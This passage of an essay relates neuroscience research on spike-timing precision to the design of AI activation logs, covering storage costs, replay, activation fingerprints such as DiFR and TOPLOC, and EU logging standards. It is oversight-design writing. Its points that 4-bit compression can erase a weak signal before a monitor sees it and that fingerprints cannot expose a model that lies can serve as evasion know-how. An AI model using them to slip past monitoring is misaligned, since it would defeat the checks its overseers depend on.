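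Experiments on awake animals found much more precise firing in the same brain area. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice feeling objects with their whiskers, in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*. More than 70% of the spikes fell in millisecond-scale periods just after a touch. Spike counts often had the lowest variance mathematically possible for their average. For example, a neuron that averages half a spike per touch has a variance of 0.5 if it fires like a Poisson process, but only 0.25 if it never fires more than once.

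*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) suggests that one circuit can be both chaotic and reliable. In its detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex, random release of neurotransmitter made the activity diverge chaotically, but weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, could briefly override the chaos and produce reliable spike times.

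The firing rate of a population of neurons can change within milliseconds. Malyshev (2013) found that neurons in slices of rat visual cortex responded to a small input within 2–2.5 ms. Part of the response came from existing spikes shifting into the peak, which left a matching dip afterwards, so this part added no spikes overall. Counting spikes over 50 ms would miss it, even though the signal is a rate averaged over many cells.

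### Measuring information at different bin widths

Suppose a neuron fires once in a 32 ms window, at 5 ms for stimulus A and at 11 ms for stimulus B. A single 32 ms bin contains one spike for either stimulus, so it gives no information about which was presented. With 8 ms bins, the two spikes fall in different bins and give one bit. Narrowing the bins to 2 ms adds no information, because the 8 ms bins already distinguish the two stimuli. If the spike times also jittered at random, narrower bins would produce more distinct spike patterns, but the extra variation would be noise.

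Nemenman and colleagues separate the two with

$$I(T,\tau) = S(T,\tau) - \langle S_n(T,\tau \mid t)\rangle_t$$

Here $T$ is the length of a word and $\tau$ is the bin width. $S$ is the entropy of all the words the neuron produces. $S_n$ is the entropy of the words at one moment $t$ across repeats of an identical stimulus, and the brackets denote its average over all moments. Narrower bins raise both entropies, and the information grows only if $S$ rises more than the average $S_n$.

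One study measured the information carried by spikes in H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. The researchers worked outdoors, using a motor to turn each fly along paths modelled on real flight, and repeated one five-second stretch 100 times to measure the noise. They divided the spike train into 25 ms "words", because a fly takes about that long to turn visual motion into movement, and counted spikes in time bins within each word. The information rate doubled as the bins narrowed from 25 ms to under 1 ms. Narrowing them from 2 ms to a fraction of a millisecond added nearly 30%, or almost one bit per word, which is enough to distinguish nearly twice as many flight paths.

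The motion was slow, with almost no power above 30 cycles per second, so the neuron was not simply copying a fast stimulus. Pairs of spikes that looked identical in 2 ms bins had different intervals in 0.2 ms bins, and these intervals corresponded to different movements. For instance, one went with a smooth reversal of direction and another with a longer period of motion in one direction.

Such measurements are difficult because narrow bins allow so many words. A 30 ms window with 1 ms bins has about a billion possible words, and 100 repeats sample almost none of them, so the usual entropy estimates are badly biased. Nemenman and colleagues instead estimated entropy from how often the same word recurred, much as one could estimate the number of days in a year from shared birthdays in a crowd. They warn that the method needs checking on each new dataset.

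Noise is also hard to identify. Some of the variation between repeats followed the brightness of the sky as clouds passed, so the formula had counted a response to the outside world as noise.

Spavieri, Eichner and Borst (2010), in *Coding Efficiency of Fly Motion Processing Is Set by Firing Rate*, recorded from H1 at many temperatures and light levels, and found that its information rate depended mainly on how often it fired rather than on the precision of its spike timing. This is consistent with the earlier result, because fine timing can carry information under any one set of conditions even if changes in firing rate explain most of the difference between conditions. Neither experiment tested whether the fly uses sub-millisecond timing to steer.

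### Moving one spike in a breathing muscle

To test whether spike timing affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change the timing while keeping the number of spikes the same. Researchers did this with Bengalese finches, songbirds whose breaths last 400–1,000 ms. They first recorded natural bursts of three spikes from single motor neurons in the muscles that push air out. The first and third spikes were 20 ms apart, and the middle one came either 10 or 12 ms after the first.

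Air pressure inside the bird differed slightly between the two patterns, though this was only a correlation. In one bird the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so someone guessing the pattern from the pressure at that moment would be right only about 52% of the time.

The researchers then imposed the patterns themselves. Moving the middle pulse by 2 ms changed the force in muscle fibres removed from the birds and the air pressure in six anaesthetised birds. They also tried nine positions for the middle pulse, and the average pressure differed in all 36 pairwise comparisons.

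The effect arises in the muscle. Spikes less than about 20 ms apart produce more force than the sum of their separate forces, and the excess grows as the spikes get closer. *Millisecond-Scale Motor Encoding in a Cortical Vocal Area* adds that birds' vocal muscles can reach peak force in under 4 ms. So a muscle can turn a small difference in timing into a different movement without another neuron having to detect it. But the artificial pulses probably drove many nerve fibres at once, so the effect of one neuron's timing on a normal breath is likely to be smaller.

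*Millisecond Spike Timing Codes for Motor Control* (Sober, Sponberg and colleagues, 2018) concludes from such evidence that rate-based theories of movement need revision. But some muscles respond mainly to firing rate. In fruit flies, Hürkey, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) found that each motor neuron for the wing's downstroke fires only once every 20 to 40 wingbeats. Its firing rate sets the level of calcium in the muscle, which controls wing power. Timing still matters, because the neurons fire in turn instead of together, which keeps the power steady. How precisely spikes must be recorded therefore depends on what receives them as well as on the neuron that sends them.

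### Information the animal uses

Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* that a feature of brain activity should count as part of the neural code only if it carries information about a stimulus and the animal uses that information to choose an action. They call the amount of information that meets both conditions *intersection information*.

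A feature can predict both the stimulus and the choice and still fail this test. Suppose two neurons both fire early after a green light and late after a blue one. An experimenter who knows when the light came on can work out the colour from the sum of their spike times, $r_1 + r_2$. The rest of the animal's brain may not have access to that onset time, in which case it can only compare the two spike times with each other, using $r_1 - r_2$. If the animal goes left whenever the first neuron fires first, the spike times predict both the colour and the choice, but the choice does not depend on the colour.

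The remedy is to compare decoding and behaviour trial by trial. In its simplest version, intersection information is the share of trials in which the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal chooses correctly. If the decoder is right 80% of the time and the animal 75%, and the two are unrelated, both will be right in 60% of trials. A share above 60% suggests a link, and the maximum is 75%. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) develops a version based on information theory. According to *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity* (2026), most studies still treat the encoding of information and its use as separate problems.

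Spike times can carry information that perception may not depend on. Panzeri and colleagues describe experiments with skin vibrations of 8–16 cycles per second, in which some neurons encoded the frequency in their spike times. But spike counts matched the subjects' performance better, which suggests that the sensation depends on firing rate. For vibrations above 100 cycles per second, and for textures, both counts and times seem to contribute.

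*On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* (Wohrer and Machens, 2015) shows how to estimate the time resolution an animal uses. The method uses joint recordings of neurons and behaviour to infer the length of the window over which the brain adds up spikes. It assumes that the brain takes a weighted sum of firing rates, so it can't test whether the brain uses rates at all.

All of these measures can mislead if the recorded feature merely varies along with another one that the brain uses. Spike counts and spike times are especially hard to separate because they come from the same spikes. Panzeri and colleagues therefore call for interventions that set one feature to a chosen value, which breaks its link with the others. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* also requires a causal demonstration before a candidate code counts as established.

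### Brette's critique of neural codes

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that the idea of a neural code is itself often misleading, for three reasons:

- What a spike count indicates depends on details of the experiment that the count doesn't contain.
- A code has meaning only for a reader who already knows what it refers to, whereas a brain has to build that knowledge from its senses and actions.
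- Spikes are events that act on other cells in a system full of feedback, and the metaphor treats them as messages passing along a one-way chain.

In one of the 27 commentaries the journal published, Schultz and Gava defended neural codes as the rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity. Brette (2019) replies in *Neural coding* that this definition also covers the heart, whose cells fire faster when an animal runs. An experimenter could decode running speed from them, but it would be odd to conclude that the heart represents speed.

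De Wit and colleagues accept that researchers focus too much on what they themselves can decode, and suggest asking what the brain could decode. Brette objects that this keeps the coding metaphor, because the brain does not turn its own activity back into a description of the stimulus. Another commentary, *Modest and immodest neural codes* (2019), argues that Brette's critique applies only to codes that scientists attribute to signals, not to codes that neurons could learn. It concedes that the latter would probably explain only a modest amount.

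Shin (2026) continues the debate in a milder form. *The neural code of perceptual inference* keeps the idea of a code but argues that researchers should judge it by how well it supports perception rather than how faithfully it represents the stimulus.

Brette and some of his critics agree that information available to an observer may be of no use to the system being observed. Likewise, an observer can record digits in an activation that may be of no use to the model. An engineer choosing a log format can apply this point without deciding whether brains use codes.

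### Comparing brains with language models

Neural circuits vary, which is a reason to doubt that one log precision will suit every layer and every model. In *Encoding performance of cortical neurons*, Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of a population of neurons depends on the number and size of its cells and on how quickly the background noise changes. Outliers and numerical noise in a transformer similarly vary between layers.

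The finch experiment has the same design as swapping the remainder $R$ of an activation, because it kept the coarse part of the signal (the number of spikes) fixed and changed only the fine part (their timing). Using a probe to read something from $R$ is more like the H1 recordings.

However, a muscle can respond directly to a spike that moves by 2 ms, because the spike is still full-sized. A change in the last digit of an activation is small by definition, so the model usually has to amplify it before it can affect the output. The fact that muscles respond to millisecond timing is therefore weak evidence that language models compute with their last digits. Nor can we infer the noise in a GPU from the noise in a rat's cortex.

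An engineer can also copy a neural network and rerun it exactly on a fixed set-up. This undermines one of the neuroscientists' methods, because the noise term in the information formula is then zero. The result therefore depends on the choice of bins, as it did in the dispute over artificial networks.

Interventions are much easier in a language model than in a brain. London and colleagues needed 13,000 stimuli to detect a change of a few hundredths of a spike per second, because a rat's brain is never in the same state twice. With a language model, a researcher can record every coordinate of its activations, change one digit and rerun the same prompt, so any difference in the output must come from that digit.

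## What an activation log should record

An AI developer doesn't have to store every activation that an investigator might later want, because it can recompute them by rerunning the model. This requires the original text, weights and software settings, which take far less space than the activations. A good log therefore keeps these, along with full-precision activations for the few cases where recomputing would be too late or too inaccurate.

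### The size of a full record

Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 coordinates, the dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B. One BF16 residual vector per layer takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 MB per token. The table shows what a billion tokens would need.

| Record | Size for a billion tokens |
|---|---|
| All 80 layers, BF16 | 1,311 TB |
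| All 80 layers, INT4 | 328 TB |
| One layer, BF16 | 16.4 TB |
| One layer, INT8 | 8.2 TB |
| One layer, INT4 | 4.1 TB |
| The tokens themselves, 4 bytes each | 0.004 TB |

Storing the step sizes adds little to these figures. A 2-byte step size for every 128 coordinates makes an INT8 log 1.6% larger.

Keeping fewer layers saves much more space than keeping fewer bits. Going from 80 layers to one divides the size by 80, while going from BF16 to INT4 only divides it by four. One layer can still take up a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the last layer's activations for 100,000 queries to Llama-3.1-70B would fill 6.7 TB, which implies about 4,096 tokens per query.

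### Recomputing activations from the text

In a replay, an investigator gives the model the whole stored conversation, including its own earlier answers, and records the activations of interest. Small numerical differences led to different text in the Feynman experiment, but they can't in a replay because the model doesn't choose any tokens.

Replay is also fast, because the model can process all the stored tokens in parallel instead of one after another. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput at three to five times that of generation. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations for a billion tokens. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 97 hours, plus time for attention over long contexts. A 10,000-token conversation would take a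 few seconds.

Activations recomputed by replay match the originals only up to numerical noise. A change of CUDA version can cause an error of roughly 0.01–0.05 per coordinate, compared with 0.165 for a typical INT4 log and 0.009 for an INT8 log. Replay on different software is therefore more accurate than an INT4 log, but an INT8 log may be closer to the originals.

So a coarse log need not lose evidence permanently, but investigators can still miss evidence if they use the log to decide which conversations to replay. In the earlier example, a probe for the weak feature had an AUC of only 0.79 on an INT4 log, so a search of that log would miss many relevant conversations, and investigators wouldn't know to replay them.

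Replay depends on more than the text and the weights. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a list of what to record for an exact replay:

- the model checkpoint, the tokenizer version and the exact prompt, including the chat template that the software wraps around each message
- the versions of the serving engine, GPU driver, CUDA and kernel libraries
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the software divided the model between them
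- the number formats of the weights and KV cache
- the batch policy, the other requests in the batch and the state of any cache shared between requests
- the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator

*Inference for Reasoning Models* treats these as necessary controls but warns that they don't guarantee identical results. With them, an investigator whose replay doesn't match can look for the reason.

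An activation log should record the chat template, which is easy to overlook. Karvonen and colleagues compared their own copy of Llama-3.1-8B with five public services offering the model, and found that two of the services used an older template with an older system prompt. An investigator who rebuilt the prompt from the visible messages alone could easily give the model the wrong input.

### When replay fails

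The most obvious failure is that the developer has deleted the weights. Weights take little storage compared with activations. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB in BF16. If the developer updated it every week for a year, all 52 versions would take 7.3 TB, which is less than the activations of one layer take in INT8 for a billion tokens. The copies have to be in the original number format.

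The log should name any adapter in use as well as the base model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, such as those LoRA fine-tuning produces, and a service may attach a different one for each customer. If the log names only the base model, the replay runs without the adapter and gives no error message.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) shows how a developer could document an adapter's training well enough for someone else to check it. In one test, the system trained a LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and saved complete checkpoints, including the state of the optimiser and random number generators and the position in the training data. It sealed these records before drawing ten training steps at random for the verifier to repeat, so whoever produced the records could not know which steps to prepare. The first seven steps matched, and the verifier stopped at the eighth. By then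 it had run for about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

A replay that uses different kernels is usually less accurate but still useful, though the loss of accuracy can be large. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching from the serving engine vLLM to Hugging Face's software changed the token scores about as much as quantizing the KV cache to FP8. This model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. In such models, the choice of experts can also depend on the other requests in the batch, so a replay may send the same conversation through different experts. Batch-invariant kernels remove much of this variation if the developer keeps the software and a compatible GPU.

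For inputs that are not text, a replay needs the original bytes of any image or audio file, the version of the software that converted the file for the model, and any hidden vectors or KV caches that other agents sent directly.

Replay also comes too late for a monitor that has to stop an answer while the model is writing it. Such a monitor normally reads activations at compute precision, but an engineer may want to compress them if the monitor runs on a different machine. At 100,000 tokens per second, one BF16 layer of the example model produces 1.6 GB per second, and all 80 layers produce 131 GB. Compressing this stream to four bits can erase a weak signal before it reaches the monitor.

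### Fingerprints for checking a replay

An investigator also needs a way to tell whether a replay matches the original run. *DiFR*, which appeared in November 2025, describes a method called Activation-DiFR that stores a few numbers per token for this purpose. It was designed to let customers check whether a company serves the model it advertises, and it works as follows:

1. The company that runs the model (the provider) and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$. It has $k$ rows and as many columns as the activation has coordinates, and $k$ is small, typically between 2 and 32.
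2. While generating text, the provider takes the activation $a$ for a token and stores only the fingerprint $f = Pa$.
3. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text and obtains its own activation $\hat{a}$ and fingerprint $\hat{f} = P\hat{a}$.
4. The verifier computes the distance $\lVert f - \hat{f} \rVert$, averages it over several tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets that threshold using runs known to be honest, including runs on other types of GPU.

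The method works because random projections roughly preserve relative distances. With 4,096 coordinates and $k = 32$, the projection shortens a typical difference between two activations by a factor of about 11. This applies to both harmless noise and serious errors, so a difference that was twice as large as another remains about twice as large. At $k = 32$, the measured distance is usually within about 12% of its expected value, and averaging over tokens makes it more reliable.

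Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the fingerprints reveal that a provider has secretly quantized the model. The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the hardest of the three they tested. The "strict" columns count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, on a scale where 0.5 still means chance performance.

| Tokens | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | FP8 KV cache, AUC | FP8 KV cache, strict AUC |
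|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The paper's main result is that two output tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an ordinary AUC above 0.999. A verifier that can tolerate only a few false alarms needs about four tokens, and detecting an FP8 cache takes about 16.

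TOPLOC, an earlier method from the company Prime Intellect, keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest coordinates in the last layer. It encodes them as a polynomial that returns a coordinate's value when the verifier enters its position. The polynomial takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token. Ong and colleagues found that large values reproduce well on different hardware while small ones often don't, which makes the large values a sensible choice to record.

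Activation-DiFR fingerprints are usually smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. To detect an FP8 cache with a strict AUC of 0.999 on Llama-3.1-8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. When the provider ran the larger Qwen model on A100 GPUs and the verifier used H200s, these rose to 7.25 and 32 bytes. Even the largest of these fingerprints would take only 32 GB for a billion tokens.

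TOPLOC has the longer record of practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the help of computers owned by people the organisers had no reason to trust. Verifiers used TOPLOC to check the text those computers generated, up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated it. They could also check only a random sample of batches, since an owner who doesn't know which batches will be checked has a reason to be honest about all of them.

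Fingerprints in an activation log show whether the model ran at the compute precision stated in the log and whether an investigator's replay is close enough to the original to rely on. A missing adapter would probably produce a large mismatch, so an investigator who found one would know to check for a missing adapter.

### What fingerprints cannot show

A matching fingerprint proves that the stated model produces those activations when it processes the text, but not that the model generated the text. A dishonest provider could get an answer some other way, run the stated model over it and store valid fingerprints.

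Karvonen and colleagues address this with a second method, Token-DiFR, which checks how the provider chose each token. Serving software commonly picks tokens by adding random numbers to the candidates' scores and taking the highest total. A verifier with the same random seed can repeat the choice, and more than 98% of tokens match. If the provider's token differs, the method measures how far its total fell below the highest total in the verifier's calculation. This needs no extra storage beyond the seed, but takes about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999.

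Both methods require the weights, so outsiders can't use them to check a closed model without the developer's help. Neither has been tested on services that use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. For these services, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the log should record which tokens the large model accepted and which it replaced.

More importantly for safety, a fingerprint reveals almost nothing about what the model was representing. If a model lies while running exactly as specified, its fingerprint will still match perfectly. A probe normally can't use the fingerprint in place of the activation either, because a random projection from 4,096 coordinates to 32 keeps on average only 0.8% of the squared length of any direction. If all the other directions have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples, the AUC for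 the strong feature falls from 0.998 to about 0.55. An investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm a replay, but still has to run the replay to study what the model was representing.

### Logging rules in the European Union

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, the logs must help identify risks and major modifications, let providers track the system's performance after release, and let the organisations using it monitor its operation. Logs for remote biometric identification must meet more specific requirements, such as recording the start and end time of each use.

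These duties do not apply yet. *Voting result* (Council of the EU, 2026) shows that an amending law was adopted on 29 June 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the new dates. Standalone high-risk systems, in eight listed categories, have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

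Two standards will supply the technical detail, but neither was final in late 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it and connects it to the AI Act. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for public comment. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft in December.

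The European standard could move quickly, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the formal vote if the public consultation is positive. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, six months before the first deadline. The first standard officially recognised under the Act, in October 2026, covers quality management, not logging, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

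Neither standard appears to have been written with neural activations in mind. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, available through iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, lists "status snapshots" as possible log contents, and these can capture the "model state". That phrase could cover activations, but the draft's definitions and general requirements do not mention them. VDE's summary of the later clauses lists error codes, timestamps, component identifiers and recovery steps.

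The draft requires providers to explain and justify the accuracy and precision of their timestamps, but its list of technical documentation has no matching requirement for the numerical precision of other logged values. The list does include a specification of the log's data structures, which would be a natural place to state a number format.

The European draft, in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, also does not mention activations in its definitions or its description of loggable events. But its definition of traceability comes close to the purpose of a fingerprint, because the logs must allow an authority or provider to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market. For hazards that could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A provider that relied on replay would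 have a reason to keep the weights for just as long, although the draft's definition refers only to reconstruction from the logs.

### Flight recorders and access for evaluators

The essay *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* also recommends replay over storing every activation. It suggests four levels of detail. The lowest keeps only identifiers, the model version and the results of safety checks. The next adds SAE features, and the third adds statistics about the residual stream. The highest keeps complete activations, and the recorder switches to it for several steps whenever a safety check raises an alarm.

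This is a reasonable way to limit storage, but a recorder that starts after the alarm misses the activations that led to it. A buffer could hold the most recent activations until the system either saves or discards them. For the 80-layer model, the last 4,096 tokens take 5.4 GB at all layers or 67 MB at one layer, so buffering every layer of every conversation would take a lot of memory. Replay can recover the earlier activations with less memory. The essay treats activations as a deterministic function of the weights, tokens and seed, which is true only within a fixed set-up, although it does list variation between GPU kernels as an open problem.

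A related difficulty is that most outside evaluators never see activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. The first lets evaluators only query the model and read its outputs. The second gives them limited access to its internals. The third gives them full access to activations and gradients (which show how the output would respond to small changes) and lets them fine-tune the model. The paper links these levels to the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms.

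Full access would let evaluators compute activations themselves at any precision, which is enough for tests before a model's release. To investigate something that happened after release, they would also need the original tokens and settings. The definitions of the three access levels do not specify a number format, so a developer could provide a 4-bit log as "activations", and an evaluator might find nothing in it solely because of its low precision.

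### A proposed precision clause

The clause below is an inference from the evidence on rounding, probes and numerical noise. It is worded so that it could fit into a logging standard or an agreement with an evaluator, but no existing law or standard contains it.

1. For every logged activation, state the layer and the exact point in the network, the compute precision and the log precision.
2. Record the scale of each vector or block, any clipping limit and any rotation.
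3. Record the share of values that rounded to zero and the share of the vector's energy that they carried.
4. Test each probe on activations in the log's format before relying on it, and repeat the test when the model or the format changes.
5. Keep a random sample of conversations at compute precision.
6. Keep activations at compute precision around serious alerts.
7. Keep everything that replay needs, with a fingerprint of the original run.

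A reader needs the first two items, the scale and the rotation, to interpret the stored numbers. Without the scale, an INT4 log is just a list of integers from −7 to 7, and without the rotation, a probe trained in the original coordinates would give meaningless results on the log.

The log needs the third item because the number of bits is a poor guide to the damage. In the 4-bit rotation experiments, the zeroed values carried 0.5% of the energy with a full rotation and up to 31% without one. A reader can count the zeros in a log but can't tell how much energy the original values had, so the software has to measure that energy before rounding, and can record it in two 2-byte numbers per vector.

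For the probe tests, developers should report recall at the false-positive rate they use in deployment, as well as AUC. If recall falls and neither a new threshold nor retraining the probe restores it, the log needs more bits or a better quantizer.

A random sample of activations is useful because nobody can predict every question that will come up later. According to the ISO draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. They can use real activations, saved at compute precision, to test new probes and log formats and to measure how closely a replay matches the original. Sampling one conversation in 1,000 takes 1.3 TB per billion tokens for the example model. However, such a sample is likely to miss rare events. If ten conversations involve sabotage, it has only a 1% chance of including any of them.

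Alerts are better suited to rare events, but saving full activations for every alert could take a lot of storage. Anthropic's screening probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and full records of that share would take 72 TB per billion tokens of traffic. Saving them only for the roughly 0.1% of traffic that later checks flag as serious would take 1.3 TB.

One INT8 layer for all traffic, the random sample, the serious alerts, the weights, the tokens and the fingerprints together take up about 11 TB per billion tokens, less than 1% of the full BF16 record. The INT8 layer makes up three quarters of the 11 TB and is the easiest part to drop, because about 100 GPU-hours of replay would reproduce it. It is worth keeping mainly for developers who expect to search old traffic often or doubt they will be able to replay it.

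### Cost, privacy and security

Eleven terabytes is manageable, but a service that processes a trillion tokens would need 11 petabytes. The ISO draft acknowledges that logging adds cost and can slow a system down, and it makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log. By the same reasoning, a developer could apply the whole clause to agents that can change important software, and keep only what replay requires for ordinary chat. Wherever a developer stores activations, the log should include the items that take little space (formats, scales, zeroed energy and fingerprints).

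Privacy is a stronger objection, because activations can contain whatever a user typed, and Anthropic's translation models can turn them back into readable English. Rounding gives little protection, since even a vector stored at 4 bits per number has far more bits than are needed to identify the conversation it came from. Developers should treat activation logs as carefully as the text itself. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* suggests encryption and rules for redacting sensitive material, and raises the question of whether users have consented to having their conversations replayed.

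If a developer already keeps the text of conversations, relying on replay creates no second copy of users' data until an investigation begins, and it makes deletion simpler. But a developer cannot replay a conversation after deleting its text, so one that promises users a 30-day limit can investigate older events only from any other records it has kept. The clause cannot remove this conflict, but it can require developers to decide in advance how long to keep conversations that triggered a serious alert, and to tell users.

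Both the logs and the old weights are security risks, because an attacker who stole a large set of activations could learn about the model's design, and every retired checkpoint is another copy of the weights to protect. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators analyse a model through a controlled interface that withholds the parameters, with temporary accounts and a record of every operation. Developers could handle replay in the same way. The evaluator would submit a probe or a question, and the developer's own servers would run the replay and return only the scores and the fingerprint comparison.
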